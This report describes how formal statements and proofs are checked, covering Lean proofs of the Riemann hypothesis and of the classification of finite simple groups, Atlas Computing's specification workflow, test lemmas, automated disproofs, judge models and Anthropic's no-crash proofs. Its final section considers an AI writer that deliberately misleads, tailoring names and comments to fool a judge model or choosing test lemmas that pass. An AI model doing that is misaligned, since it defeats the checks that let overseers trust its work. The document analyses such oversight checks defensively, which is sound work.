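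### How much someone has to read

Two of the largest Lean proofs of 2026 differ greatly in how much someone has to read to trust the statement.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. To check that Alpöge had proved this exact statement, community members put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, to confirm that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's library.

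*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also records that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. This rules out an altered definition in a local copy of Mathlib.

The statement also predates Alpöge's proof by well over a year, so its writers could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe it as part of a project that also proved an established theorem about primes, which means the related definitions had already supported known mathematics.

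The classification of finite simple groups required much more new material. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to write the proof in 24 days.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Lean proof | 17 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Where the statement is | Mathlib | Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library |
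| Key definitions outside Mathlib | None | About 5,600 lines |

The 5,600 lines define the groups on the theorem's list, including 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups.

A successful proof is evidence that no faulty definition has left a group off the list. Suppose an AI system had defined M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, as a different group. Unless another entry happened to cover the real M₁₁, the proof would fail where it had to show that a group with the properties of M₁₁ is on the list. Because the theorem covers every finite simple group, one valid proof tests all 26 sporadic definitions for this kind of mistake.

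The proof can't rule out an extra or overly broad entry, but separate work on the individual groups could help detect one. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups, including M₁₁, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. A Lean proof that these groups match the corresponding entries in Axiom's statement would be evidence for those 15 definitions, independent of the classification proof.

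A successful proof is also stronger evidence that the formal statement is faithful for the classification than it would be for an open conjecture. Mathematicians already accepted the classification, so they expected a faithful statement to be provable and many faulty ones not to be, which they cannot expect for an open conjecture. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts could instead rely on a statement they had read before there was a proof.

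## Atlas Computing's proposal and the methods for checking specifications

Atlas Computing is a small nonprofit that wants people to write down the rules a system must obey and wants AI to prove that its output obeys them. Evan Miyazono founded it in October 2023. He has a doctorate in applied physics and previously led research at the software company Protocol Labs. Atlas raised nearly $1 million, mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

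Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and that attackers can act at once while defenders need time to deploy patches. Verification could rule out many weaknesses in advance, but it has cost too much for most software. Even in a project that Atlas cites as encouraging, verified code cost about twice as much as comparable unverified code. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) adds that few people are qualified to do verification, and suggests that AI could soon fill the gap.

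Atlas's plans amount to the following division of labor:

1. A person describes the requirements in ordinary language or supplies existing code.
2. An AI system drafts a formal specification.
3. The person examines the draft with tools that explain it, compare it with alternatives and look for edge cases.
4. A separate system writes a program, with a proof or other evidence that it meets the specification.
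5. Software checks the evidence automatically.

The specification can stay in use after the program is replaced. If the program depends on a library that changes, AI can write a new version and a new proof that it meets the old specification, so one careful review of the specification could serve many versions. A mistake in the specification would also carry over to every new version.

AI has already greatly reduced the effort needed for steps 4 and 5. Step 3 is the uncertain one, and Atlas's current project addresses it. Two Schmidt Sciences profiles, *Evan Miyazono* and *Daniel Windham*, describe a planned AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications of computer code. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, is funding Miyazono and Atlas's chief technology officer, Windham, to build it.

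The profiles don't explain how the tool will work, so the five steps are the best guide to its likely design. Atlas was already working towards something similar by 2024, when *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, a talk about a roadmap by Atlas and the Topos Institute, promised simple demonstrations of what language models could do without special preparation. In August 2026, Schmidt Sciences still described the funded tool as something Atlas "will design and develop". Atlas does not appear to have released it or published an evaluation, so the evidence for step 3 has to come from other people's methods.

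### Reviewing a specification without reading it

Most people who know what a program should do can't read Lean or Verus. If they ask a language model to explain a formal statement, they review the explanation, which may describe what the statement was supposed to mean rather than what it does mean. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) contrasts this with testing, since a person can understand and confirm a bug report, while the definitions behind a proof are hard to check. Keles is optimistic about verification overall, but notes that people used to trust verified systems because specialists had staked their reputations on them, reviewed them at length and built on them. AI produces verified software much too fast for that, and Keles guesses at a thousandfold increase in volume.

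Atlas proposes that people should be able to interrogate a specification with "non-learned tools", meaning conventional programs that don't rely on a language model's judgment. In the sorting example, suppose an AI system drafts two specifications. Draft A requires only that the output be in order, and draft B also requires it to contain the same elements as the input. A tool could search for a case where the drafts disagree and find that, for the input 3, 1, 2, draft A accepts an empty list and draft B rejects it. Someone who can't read either draft can easily say which is right about this case.

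Comparing two drafts fails if both leave out the same requirement, because both then accept the bad case. The tool could still display outputs that both drafts accept, but it would have to find one that reveals the omission among a huge number. In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono asks whether a tool could sort the states that a program can reach into labeled clusters, and whether the clusters would separate intended from unintended behavior. That is still an open question. The approach also suits programs better than mathematics, because a theorem about infinite objects usually can't be run on examples.

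A little evidence suggests that non-experts can help. LeanSide's students recognized most of the unfaithful translations, but they were checking translations of single linear algebra steps that they had written themselves. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that review became significantly easier when the company had Claude display Lean theorems next to the English statements from its paper. Succinct didn't measure how many errors its reviewers missed, and a reviewer still has to know some Lean to compare the two.

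### Test lemmas and attempted disproofs

*Formal Conjectures* has the best-documented checking process for mathematics. Its maintainers encourage anyone who adds a definition to prove simple facts about it, called test lemmas. The collection contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop the basic theory of new definitions. Together these make up more than a third of the collection, and about 98% of them have proofs.

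One of the collection's corrected errors shows what a test lemma can do. In a group, a set of generators is a set of elements from which all the others can be built. The growth function counts how many elements can be built from at most n generators or their inverses. A group has polynomial growth if constants C and d exist for which this count is at most C·nᵈ. The original Lean definition required the bound for every natural number n, including 0:

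- At n = 0, the count is 1, because the identity element needs no generators.
- If d is 1 or more, C·0ᵈ is 0, so the bound fails.
- If d is 0, C·n⁰ is just C, so the count can never exceed a fixed number and the group must be finite.

The definition therefore excluded every infinite group. The integers under addition should have polynomial growth, since the generator 1 gives a count of 2n + 1, which is at most 3n for every n ≥ 1. A contributor who tried to prove this as a test lemma would have failed and probably found the mistake, but a test lemma about a finite group would have passed. Test lemmas help most when they cover both typical and edge cases, which somebody has to think of.

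Automated provers are used to find errors that nobody thought to test for. Besides the regular runs across the collection, AlphaProof attempts new submissions before the maintainers accept them. The results mostly reveal misformalizations rather than discoveries.

These searches sometimes also expose an error in the source. Erdős Problem 918 asks for a graph that has ℵ₂ vertices (the next infinity after ℵ₁) and needs ℵ₂ colors (its chromatic number), although every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs far fewer. One early paper specified at most ℵ₀ colors for these subgraphs, where ℵ₀ is the infinity of the counting numbers. Another omitted "at most", and a draft Lean version required exactly ℵ₀. That version is trivial if a subgraph may leave out edges, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one color. Commenters on Bloom's website noticed this, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution even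 for subgraphs that keep all their edges. The draft matched the website's wording, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

Attempted disproofs still miss many errors. The 100-statement set that the maintainers audited included four statements that could not be proved as written. AlphaProof attempted the whole set in ten runs at each of two search budgets and disproved nothing. This result somewhat understates what AlphaProof can catch, since earlier searches had probably already removed the easy cases. Even so, a failed search for a disproof is weak evidence that a statement is true, let alone faithful.

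Provers can also look for vacuous statements. For a theorem of the form "if A and B, then C", a prover tries to derive a contradiction from A and B alone. If it succeeds, nothing satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies to nothing. To rule out vacuity, someone has to give an example that satisfies both conditions. For a theorem about polynomials with odd coefficients, x + 1 could serve as the example, and trying to prove that it qualifies would have exposed the faulty definition described earlier.

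None of these checks detects a statement that is true and has satisfiable conditions but is weaker than intended. Even after this kind of filtering, experts judged only 60% of AlphaProof's translations of olympiad problems correct.

### Tests for each requirement

A program's specification can be tested against concrete inputs and outputs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, a Microsoft Research paper, presents VeriSpecGen, a system that links each test to a single requirement in the informal description.

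In the sorting example, a test for the requirement that the output keep the input's elements pairs the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output, which the specification should reject. If the specification accepts the pair, the link shows which requirement it fails to express, and a model can repair only that clause. The links also let people read a requirement and its tests without reading the formula between them.

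The method tests only the requirements that the model lists. Suppose a clerk wants records sorted by date, with records from the same day kept in their original order, but writes only "sort by date". If the model doesn't list the second requirement, the specification can pass every test and still allow same-day records to be shuffled. If the model misreads the description and also decides what the correct outputs are, the tests can contain the same mistake.

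A pass rate on tests like these measures agreement with the tests, so it usually overestimates faithfulness. In Verus-SpecGym, for example, scores fell under stricter tests.

### Judge models and expert reviewers

A judge model can compare a formal statement with its source in seconds, and may detect a missing condition that no test covers. But the judge in Verus-SpecGym missed about a quarter of the failures that the tests caught, and Meta's AI judges did not prevent the errors that McCarthy reported. *Formal Conjectures* uses judge models more cautiously. Gemini and other tools flag possible discrepancies, and people decide what to do about them. In that role, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed error leaves the reviewer no worse off than without the model, as long as the reviewer doesn't check less carefully because the model found nothing.

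People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Before the first release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and outside specialists also audited the general setup and the initial problems. The later audit shows that even these checks are not enough to make a whole collection reliable.

Experts are still the best defense against errors in the source, such as the condition missing from Erdős Problem 75. Translating problems into Lean also raises questions that regularly lead Bloom to clarify the wording on the website.

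People who know both the subject and the formal language have little time to spare, and Miyazono hopes AI will relieve this shortage. AI can take over the proofs and much of the drafting, but every new statement gives these experts more to read.

### One property for many programs

Another way to reduce the reading is to prove the same simple property of many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported such a project with the company Theorem, covering 123 open-source libraries.

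The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, not just those a fuzz test tries.

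EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the team proved that 239 of these test programs, when compiled, exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). The work took a few weeks.

"Doesn't crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a text parser, so nobody had to formalize 123 informal descriptions of what the libraries are for, and one careful reading of the general definition helps with all 239 proofs. The bugs that Claude found along the way are good evidence that the property is meaningful. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

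The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers library code only as the test program uses it. Another program could call the same library in a different way and crash it.
- It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor. The same library compiled for another processor is different machine code.
- Where Claude patched a bug first, the proof applies to the patched code, not to older copies in use.
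- It mostly doesn't say whether the output is right. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input wouldn't crash, and would fail only if an assertion compared the result with the original data.

The team also had to describe the processor and the relevant behavior of Linux in Rocq. Keles points out that proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust a compiler. The descriptions of the machine and the operating system still need validation, though, because an error in them could affect all 239 proofs. Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and every assumption the proof depends on.

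A standard property therefore works well for a narrower problem than the one Atlas wants to solve. Atlas wants people to set rules for what a particular system must do, and those rules differ between systems. The Anthropic project included a step in that direction. According to OpenNET, Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, RFC 1950. The proof shows this only if the formal version of RFC 1950 is faithful to the document.

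### When the writer is also the judge, or wants to mislead

Most of these checks depend on the checker making different mistakes from the writer, and on the writer trying to get the specification right. Both conditions can fail with AI systems. There is little direct evidence on deliberately misleading specifications, so the assessments below are based on how each check works.

| Check | If one model writes and judges | If the writer wants to mislead |
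|---|---|---|
| Test lemmas | The model may build the same misunderstanding into the definition and the lemmas | The writer can choose lemmas that pass |
| Search for disproofs and vacuous conditions | Anything it finds is still reliable, because the kernel checks it | Exposes false and vacuous statements, but not ones that are subtly too weak |
| Tests that other people wrote beforehand | Still work for the cases they cover | Still work, especially if the writer hasn't seen them |
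| Judge model | May repeat its own misreading | The writer can tailor names and comments to persuade it |
| Expert review | Still works | Works if the expert reads the definitions and ignores the reassuring names |
| Standard property | Still works if people have reviewed the property | Works if the writer can't change the property or the description of the machine |

Using a second model as the judge should help with accidental errors, but less than one might expect if both models learned from similar data and misread the same conventions.

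Who wrote the specification matters much less for finding bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. A programmer can confirm each bug in the real code, so a bug counts even if the formal model that revealed it is partly wrong. A programmer can't confirm a result of no bugs in the same way, and Tolmach and Klaus conclude that a run like this doesn't yet show that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that.

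A misleading writer is harder to deal with, because they could use a definition that behaves normally on every small example and differs only on cases nobody is likely to try. That would be less obvious than Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture. The most dependable protection is to use a statement the writer doesn't control. In 2026, for example, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere, against statements already in *Formal Conjectures*. For new software, somebody has to write or closely read the trusted statement first.

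A statement with a blank in it can leave the solver some control over its meaning. The *Formal Conjectures* paper uses the example of finding the value of 1/2 × 2. If the solver fills in 0 as a natural number, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 and accepts the answer. If the solver fills in 1 as a fraction, Lean uses ordinary division and accepts that too. The maintainers now specify the type of number before anyone supplies an answer.
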